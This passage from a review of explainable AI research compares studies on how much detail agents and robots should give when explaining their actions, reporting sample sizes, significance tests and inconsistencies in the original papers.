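- **The groups were very small.** With ten people in each, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

A third group could also edit the tree between rounds, for example by changing a condition or an action. In the kitchen where players could choose whether to collaborate, this group scored significantly higher than the group that could only view the tree. The detail in a tree may be more valuable to people who can use it to change the agent.

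People familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds in the same kitchen. Computer science experience made a similar difference in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment with a simulated car. But the 2024 analysis doesn't appear to separate people who saw a tree from people who didn't, so familiarity with trees may simply indicate technical experience.

Making an agent simple enough to explain can make it perform worse. In simulated games, the agents with readable trees scored an average of 315 in the first kitchen and 171 in the second, while an agent controlled by an ordinary neural network scored 403 and 295. In the first kitchen, people who played with the neural network also scored significantly higher than each of the four groups whose agents used trees, including the group that could edit them.

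### How often an agent should explain itself

The Minecraft agent fetched materials for a builder. Gyevnar and Towers call this support, and distinguish it from cooperation, where a person and an agent have to work together in the same environment. Overcooked is closer to cooperation because either player can do most of the jobs.

In the Overcooked experiment described earlier, Fernandes and Sardinha paired 38 people with a trained agent, which announced its current subtask to some of them. It chose from 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup. Announcements of its individual movements, such as "moving south three tiles then pressing interact", would be more detailed but harder to use.

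According to *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which introduced this kind of agent, Overcooked players have to coordinate both their subtasks and their movements. They shouldn't both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and they shouldn't walk into each other. Announcing a subtask can prevent the first mistake, but it gives a partner little information about which way the agent will move.

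Fernandes and Sardinha at first showed an explanation at every time step. In a pilot with eight graduate students, people couldn't keep up with the messages, though each was short, and concentrated on the game. The agent often changed its choice of subtask briefly even while it was working on one job, so many messages didn't help people coordinate with it.

In the main experiment, the agent explained itself only in four situations: when the person was in its way, when it was about to do something essential to the soup, when it had walked a certain distance since its last message, or when it changed subtask. It had to wait at least six seconds after each message, so it could send at most about 14 messages in an 80-second session.

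This made the messages easier to follow, but the agent could switch subtasks between messages, which would make its last message wrong. An agent that explains itself less often needs to keep to its plans for longer, or its partner will rely on old information.

The 11-point gap in average scores reported earlier was not significant and equals about half a soup per session, since each soup is worth 20 points. Workload ratings did not differ significantly either.

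The clearest effect was that people felt a weaker bond with the agent when it spoke. In the full version of the paper, this result remains significant after a correction for testing 13 scales (p = 0.003). But in the short version published at a conference, Fernandes and Sardinha report no significant effect on any of these scales. The two versions also give different rates of improvement for people without announcements (4.6 and 5.4 points per session), so the researchers seem to have changed their analysis. Only ten people heard the agent speak, and the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

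The experiment did not compare levels of detail. The text and speech contained the same words, and nobody received a longer explanation or an announcement of the agent's individual movements.

### Explaining several changes by their common cause

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) did vary the level of detail in *Are We On The Same Page?*, and their short explanations are closer to the abstract causal explanations discussed earlier. In their scenario, an earthquake has trapped someone in an office building and a robot has come to guide them out. The person knows the building as it was before the earthquake, so the robot has to explain why its route differs from the one they expect.

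The robot's higher-level explanations give a general cause, such as a power cut, and its lower-level explanations give individual effects, such as a locked door or a broken lift. The robot starts at the higher level and adds effects only until the person understands. The scenario has 13 possible lower-level changes, which the researchers sorted into five groups.

Reinforcement learning has a different role here than in the other experiments. The program uses it to learn from people's examples which explanations to give, while a planning program works out the robot's route.

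The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 54 responses, covering ten scenarios. Participants played the trapped person. They read the robot's explanations, watched animations of its actions, predicted what it would do next, and said whether it was behaving as they expected. The researchers had inserted three random actions among the 36, so an ideal participant would question exactly three.

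The experiments compared the two-level explanations with two earlier methods that explain every change individually. One spreads its explanations over the journey, and the other orders them so that each builds on the last.

| Explanations | Average number per scenario | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 4.3 | 94.4% | 3.2 |
| Individual, spread over the journey | 9.3 | 86.6% | 4.7 |
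| Individual, in a helpful order | 9.0 | 77.5% | 7.2 |

People who read the two-level explanations also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure, and the researchers report significant differences in workload between the methods.

These results favour abstraction, but the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The paper describes them as the accuracy of the plan, but also as how often the program's output matched people's responses, which measures the program rather than people's understanding of the robot. The number of questioned actions is clearer. People who read the individual explanations questioned more of the robot's sensible actions, so they had probably understood its plan less well. But an average of 3.2 questioned actions doesn't show that people questioned the right three.

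There were also fewer two-level explanations, and the program had learned from people which ones to give. Either difference could have helped as much as the grouping. The researchers excluded people who took more than four minutes, which may have removed those who found the explanations hardest. The participants were only playing a role online, so they didn't have to do another job while they read.

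### Fitting the amount of information to experience

The Minecraft results suggest that experts need less explanation than novices. Zhou's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation* (2023), started from the opposite hypothesis. Experienced video game players tend to take in information better, so Zhou expected them to benefit from more of it and beginners from less.

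In Zhou's experiment, 42 people played a simple rescue game with a programmed agent. Rocks and trees blocked the rooms, and the team had to clear them to reach up to 25 victims within a time limit. Each participant played once with short messages and once with long ones, in random order. When the agent found a large rock, for example, the two versions were as follows:

- **Short:** the agent has found a large rock at a certain room and suggests removing it together.
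- **Long:** the same, plus that the agent could remove it alone, how many seconds they would save by working together, and that it will wait if the person agrees.

Zhou divided the participants into 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts, based on how often they played video games and how well they did in a practice game. The table gives p-values for the effect of the longer messages and for whether that effect depended on experience.

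| Measure | Effect of longer messages | Difference by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 0.957 | 0.409 |
| Workload | 0.980 | 0.231 |
| Explanation satisfaction | 0.241 | 0.373 |
| Trust | 0.480 | 0.084 |

None of these results is statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that matching the amount of information to people's gaming experience helps. However, groups of 12 to 16 people are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Average satisfaction was also above 4 out of 5 for both versions, which left little room for one to score higher than the other.

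The added information may also have been little use. When the agent could remove an obstacle alone, it recommended working together only if that would save time. People who followed this advice didn't need to know how many seconds they would save. Guo and colleagues propose that a detail is worth adding if it improves a decision, but here the short message already contained the agent's recommendation.

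Zhou cites an experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues in which people managed several unmanned vehicles with the help of an AI assistant. When the assistant gave more information, the participants performed better and trusted it more.

General conclusions about expertise are hard to draw from these experiments because "expert" means something different in each. In the Minecraft experiment, experts were people who built quickly. In Zhou's, most were frequent players who also did well in practice. Fernandes and Sardinha call their participants experts because the participants rated their own familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Someone can be good at games and still know very little about a particular agent. A better test of whether experience reduces the need for detail would be to measure how well people can already predict the agent, then give them explanations of different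 lengths.

Zhou also asked people which version of the agent they preferred, but the published figures are inconsistent. Zhou reports that half of the participants preferred the short messages and seven people, a sixth of the total, preferred the long ones. But the breakdown by experience lists 15 people who preferred the long messages, eight intermediate players and seven experts. Of the 28 people who gave a reason for their preference, 12 gave one unrelated to the explanations, such as that one robot moved faster, even though the two robots differed only in their messages.

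## What people say they prefer

Zhou measured how well people worked with an agent and also asked which version they preferred. Several other studies rely mainly on asking people what they prefer. These preferences matter because people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

### Ample information about a simple agent

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) built a program that answers questions such as "why do you go up and then right, instead of right and then up?". It simulates the agent's policy and the user's alternative, puts the consequences of each into words, and removes those they share.

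Suppose the delivery robot chooses to charge before setting out. This makes the parcel late, but if the robot left at once, its battery would run out on the way. The short contrastive answer gives only the outcome unique to the robot's choice, which is the late delivery. A longer one adds that leaving at once would have stranded the robot. Both omit the lift because the robot uses it whether or not it charges first.

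Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The explanations differed in whether they covered the next action or the whole policy, and in whether they gave every consequence or only a contrast. People picked the explanation in each pair that most helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that covered the agent's strategy and contained ample information. The questionnaire asked about length separately, and the researchers don't single it out as something people wanted.

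They also warn that the grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, so people learned little from an explanation of it. People might have a weaker preference for explanations of strategy when an agent's individual actions are puzzling. Because nobody had to predict the agent's actions, the survey can't show whether the explanations people chose were the ones that helped them most.

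### A full answer or only the difference

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full and shortened explanations of the same actions. A BDI agent works from beliefs, desires and intentions. Its designer writes its goals and plans by hand, so a program can read the reasons for an action directly from them, which isn't possible with an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

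In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to the kitchen to get coffee. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card has only two parts, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use that one. In 1,000 sets of plans that Winikoff generated at random, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

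In a survey, one group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. Winikoff analysed 104 responses, about 35 per group. At the end, everyone saw both full and contrastive explanations for six situations and said which they preferred.

| Action | Reason given in the short version | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | They are all at home | Short (p = 0.002) |
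| Robot mixes ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Short (p < 0.001) |
| Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full (p = 0.004) |
| Drone with a low battery flies to a charger | It was not at the charger | Full (p < 0.001) |
| Drone hands supplies to a rescuer | It is with the rescuer and holds undelivered supplies | Neither (p = 0.29) |
| Drone flies to the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Neither (p = 0.81) |

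In the two situations where people preferred the full version, the short one left out the obvious reason. For the pancake, it explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing it, but not that the first side was done. For the drone, it explained why the drone flew to the charger instead of charging on the spot, but not that the battery was low. Winikoff suggests that people may not have had the program's alternative, tossing the pancake, in mind. The same account fits the drone. These people may have wanted an answer to a different question rather than more detail in general.

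The survey also asked the first two groups whether their explanations had too little detail, too much, or about the right amount. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation, and neither did their ratings of the explanations' quality. Each person had seen only one version at that point, and people can find either version acceptable on its own but still clearly prefer one when they see both.

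The group given contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than the group given full explanations, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The group without explanations fell in between. In two situations, people who had read full explanations were less sure that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have lowered trust in the drone because two of the three described its task as guiding a rescuer, although it had been asked to deliver supplies.

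### More words or a reason

"Ample information" can mean a fuller description of what happened or a reason for it. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, varied the two separately. Their robot arm sorted cubes onto shelves and needed help when a cube was the wrong one or out of reach. Its messages were either brief or wordy ("verbosity") and either included a reason or did not ("justification"), which gave four levels of explanation.

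In both versions of the dialogue, the robot first said only that an error had occurred. If the user asked what was wrong, it described the error more fully but gave no reason. If the user then asked why, it gave a reason, which was brief in one version and wordy in the other. In one brief explanation, the robot said that the item was incorrect and told the user to swap the cube. In one wordy explanation, it said that it couldn't reach the item because the item was outside the camera's view, and asked the user to move it inside the square.

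Five of the ten participants fixed the error with the brief reasons, and eight did with the wordy ones. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance, and Kumar and Edan call their work a feasibility study. They measured whether people could fix the problem, not which dialogue they liked, so the result neither supports nor contradicts van der Waa and colleagues' survey. Their design could answer a question the survey left open if a larger group used and rated all four levels.

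### Precise and irrelevant details in everyday explanations

Psychologists have studied the same choice with ordinary events. In two online experiments published in 2017, each with 61 people, participants read a news report about a landslide or a poor strawberry harvest and rated three explanations of it. For the landslide, these were:

- **Abstract:** the hill had fine particles, a steep slope and sparse vegetation.
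- **Precise:** the particles were 2/64 of an inch across, the slope was 37 degrees and plants covered 13 percent of the hill.
- **Precise with irrelevant facts:** the same, plus the colour of the particles, whether the plants were edible, and where the hill was in relation to a local festival.

People rated the abstract explanation lowest, about half a standard deviation below the precise one. The irrelevant facts did not significantly lower the ratings, although the same people said those facts had almost nothing to do with the landslide.

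Each of four further experiments used short explanations of 12 everyday events, such as a car accident after an evening of drinking. Each event had two explanations that differed in one detail, and people rated them on a slider from "poor" to "excellent".

| People | Precise explanation | Alternative | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics | The same, plus the name of the bar | 76.2 and 69.7 |
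| 60 | Eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics | "An excessive amount of alcohol" | 77.1 and 67.3 |
| 44 | Precise cause, with new events | The same, plus an irrelevant detail | 74.7 and 73.7 |
| 36 | Ethyl chloride caused a warehouse fire | A highly flammable material caused it | 68.2 and 82.5 |

All of these differences were significant except the third. People tolerated irrelevant detail in two sets of materials and rated explanations with it lower in another, so the results don't show that they like it. They preferred precise explanations only when they could understand them. Anyone who reads that a driver drank eight shots of vodka knows that the driver had drunk too much, so the precise version also conveys the abstract one. Few people know that ethyl chloride burns easily, and in that case they preferred the abstract version by a wider margin than they had preferred the precise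 one before. A visitor would probably have the same difficulty with the delivery robot's action values of 9 and −11.

### When people accept a shorter claim

In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo propose that people balance wanting a causal claim to be compressed, meaning that it makes fewer distinctions, with wanting it to be informative about the effect.

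The theory measures how much information a set of causes gives about an effect:

information = Σ *q*(*c*) × *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) × log₂[*p*(*e* | do(*c*)) / *p*(*e*)]

Here *c* is a condition someone could set up, *q*(*c*) is how often they set it up, and *e* is an outcome. The term *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) is the chance of the outcome once they set up that condition, and *p*(*e*) is its overall chance. The sum covers every condition and outcome, and the result is in bits. The loss from compression is the information in the detailed version minus the information in the short one.

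In the first experiment, 450 people read about an invented insect that can develop blue wings. In one version, 98 percent of larvae developed them in a warm, humid tank, 70 percent in a warm, dry tank, and 1 percent in a cold tank, whether humid or dry. If all four tanks are equally common, knowing both temperature and humidity gives about 0.69 bits of information about whether a larva will develop blue wings. Knowing only the temperature gives 0.63 bits, so leaving out humidity loses 0.06 bits.

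People then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. The short claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the most informative detailed one was that a warm, humid tank does. In a second experiment, with different percentages, 483 people rated the short claim first, on its own. The last column shows how many people rated the short claim above that detailed one.

| Blue wings, warm and humid | Blue wings, warm and dry | Bits lost | Preferred the short claim |
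|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, people rated the short claim higher when humidity made no difference, and the detailed claim higher when humidity made a large difference. But the preference for the short claim was mild. Even when humidity made no difference, more than 60 percent of people rated the detailed claim at least as highly.

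Later experiments gave people a decision to make, such as which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock. One type of an ingredient helped at least 85 percent of patients and another type helped 70 percent. When the pharmacy stocked anything that helped at least half of patients, the type didn't affect the decision, and people rated the short and detailed claims about equally. When the threshold was 80 percent, they preferred the claim that specified the type. Another 400 people wrote their own summaries, and they also distinguished the types more often when the decision depended on it. This fits how Guo and colleagues value an explanation.

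In the last experiment, 202 people played a game in which they could buy one of two note cards about healing plants. The short card said that mushrooms were stronger than flowers, and the detailed one ranked all five plants. When both cost 100 coins, a large majority bought the detailed card. When it cost 120 coins, many more chose the short one, especially if the mushrooms were nearly equal in strength. (A second version of this experiment confirmed the effect of price but not the effect of how much information the short card lost.)

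### Whether the two accounts conflict

The landslide experiments suggest that people like detail, but the insect experiments suggest that they like compression. Kinney and Lombrozo argue that the earlier work involved a different task. Explaining why one landslide happened differs from describing what causes landslides in general, and people may use different standards for each.

Another difference is that people in the insect experiments could see from the percentages whether humidity mattered. Readers of the landslide report had no figures for other hills, so they couldn't tell whether 37 degrees was well past the danger point or only just past it. Replacing the number with "steep" might have lost useful information, so a preference for the precise slope is compatible with the compression account.

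The results for particle colour are harder to reconcile with the compression account. People said that colour was not a cause of the landslide, so leaving it out lost no information about the landslide, and the account predicts that they should have preferred the explanation without it. They did so in only one of the three comparisons. But the insect experiments also found only a mild dislike of useless detail, so the disagreement is about a small effect. In both sets of results, people objected much more when an explanation left out something informative than when it included something harmless.

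The rest of the preference for detail may be due to how little time the extra detail took to read. One more fact about a hill takes a second, and the raters had nothing else to do. In the game, most people also took the extra detail when there was no penalty for it. Someone loading parcels beside the delivery robot loses time reading each extra fact, so these ratings probably overstate how much detail that person would want.

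If the difference between single events and general claims matters, people should want more precise detail when they ask about one decision than when they read a summary of a whole policy. The researchers didn't test this on agents. An experiment could do so by using the same agent and facts for everyone, and asking some people to rate explanations of a single action and others to rate rules for the agent's behaviour.

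### What a designer can learn from ratings

Ratings can help designers find explanations that don't answer the user's question. A designer who saw that people disliked the short explanation of the drone's flight would have good reason to look for a missing fact. The rating doesn't identify that fact, because the full version added several at once. Asking people to rate a short version that also mentions the low battery would show whether they wanted the other facts too.

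In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people used explanations of the data used to train AI systems. They preferred the detailed explanations and felt they understood more, even though these took more mental effort. Letting people reveal the information in stages did not reduce the effort much, but it made them feel they had learned more.

Small differences in ratings deserve less weight. In Winikoff's survey, the 131 people who passed the attention checks rated their trust in each machine both by answering one question per situation and by completing a longer questionnaire. Winikoff excluded 27 of them because their two results differed by at least 2 points out of 10 for one of the machines.

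People can feel informed without understanding, as the Minecraft ratings that favoured the decision tree suggested. Kulesza and colleagues measured how informed people felt and how well they understood in an experiment with 17 participants and a program that recommended songs. They varied how complete the explanations were, for example by including an overview of how the program worked. They also varied soundness by describing either the program's real method, which combined 100 decision trees, or a simpler stand-in. The simplest stand-in used one feature of a song, such as its loudness. After each song, participants said why they thought the program had chosen it, and the researchers scored their mental models by counting correct and incorrect statements.

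Three of the four highest scores came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. Most people given explanations of medium soundness and completeness scored low, though the researchers had expected these explanations to work best. People given complete explanations also saw more benefit relative to the effort, even when the explanations were unsound. Each group had four or five people, so these results are only suggestive.

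Participants could not tell which kind of fault an explanation had. Those given complete but unsound explanations rated them as slightly more sound than complete. They also trusted their explanations least, although their mental models were the second best on average. Those given sound but incomplete explanations trusted them more but had some of the worst mental models, so a designer choosing between these two versions by trust alone would have picked the one that taught people less.
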